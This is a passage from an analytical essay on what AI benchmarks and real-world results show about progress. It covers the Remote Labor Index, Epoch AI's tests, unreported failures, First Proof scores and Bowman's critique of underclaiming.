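Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests to rise along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI can take over a whole profession. The index leaves out teamwork and tasks that involve talking to the client, which are large parts of many jobs.

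A model that succeeds on long projects may still fail on short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that models' pass rates did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models scored 65% on average in October. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that Epoch researcher Anson Ho took from his own job. The tasks were different, so this isn't a measured trend, but it points the same way as the index. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models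 met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2, which passes 41.3% of freelance projects.

### What the reply does not establish

These cases show that whole systems have improved, but they provide much less evidence about the methods inside them. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof to credit to the start-up's research system and how much to Anthropic's model. Developers also change many things from one model to the next, and much of the gain comes from growth in effective compute. The developers of Fable 5.2 could have used dozens of published techniques that contribute nothing, and its success on freelance projects would not show which ones.

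Successes are also easier to hear about than failures. OpenAI released a large batch of proofs in October 2026, and Aaronson was surprised not to find the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture among them, since the company had surely tried it. Nobody outside the company knows how many other problems it tried and failed to solve. Unreported failures don't make a published proof any less valid, though they can make the best of many benchmark scores misleading. But without them, outsiders can't tell how often a system solves a problem it is given.

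With a fixed list of problems, failures can be counted as well as successes. First Proof is a set of research-level mathematics questions, and Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of the ten in the second batch. That was in June, before the proofs described above. With ten questions the standard error is about 15 percentage points, but the result still suggests that success at research mathematics was already more than a rare accident. The organisers of the forecasting contests and the Remote Labor Index also count failures.

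The last limitation is that most of this evidence comes from tasks with easily checked answers, where progress may well be fastest. The Remote Labor Index is a partial exception, since no program can yet judge whether a client would accept an animation, and its scores have also risen quickly. But it excludes projects that were too hard to evaluate, and Epoch's results suggest that performance on less tidy work is improving from a lower level.

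### Bowman's charge against the critics

In 2021 Samuel Bowman, then a language researcher at New York University, argued that critics of hype can also mislead people. *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution* accepts that hype is widespread, but says that researchers who try to correct it often deny real successes, which Bowman calls underclaiming. They typically cite an old model's failure as if it applied to current models.

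Bowman's leading example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average score of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers kept citing this result for years as a weakness of language technology in general, although all 16 models were older than BERT and later models handled the same trick much better. Bowman worried that if critics say systems can't do things that users can see them do, people may stop listening to the critics' warnings about harm and fail to prepare for more powerful systems.

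Bowman's complaint is compatible with the charge of overstatement, because both object to comparisons with something weaker than the best available. Beating an untuned baseline makes a new method look too good, and citing an outdated model makes current systems look worse than they are. Bowman's complaint applies to the claim that search had peaked in 2009, which *Science* repeated after BERT had already beaten the old record methods. The study behind that claim had nonetheless correctly found weak baselines.

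Findings about the limits of AI now go out of date quickly. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks this was probably true at the time but that the models are now close. He works with an AI forecasting company, which gives him an interest in saying so, but the Metaculus results show the same change. Critics can avoid the problem by naming the model and the date.

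Bowman's argument doesn't weaken the re-tests of methods, because those results don't go out of date in the same way. When researchers showed that a loss function from 2006 nearly matched its successors, they were correcting claims in published papers, and a better model in 2026 doesn't make those claims true.

### Which version of the claim fails

AI systems have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and forecasting bots have closed most of their gap with professional forecasters. This independent evidence refutes the strong version of the claim, that AI systems can do little more than before and that better scores mostly reflect flawed tests.

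This evidence does not weaken the narrower claim that papers often exaggerate what their own method adds, or the warning against reading much into a two-point lead on a public benchmark.

The evidence also doesn't show how fast general ability is growing. A proof doesn't measure ability on a scale, and the Remote Labor Index covers only certain kinds of projects. Its best pass rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, so agents can complete about 16 times as many of those projects, but they aren't necessarily 16 times as capable at work in general.
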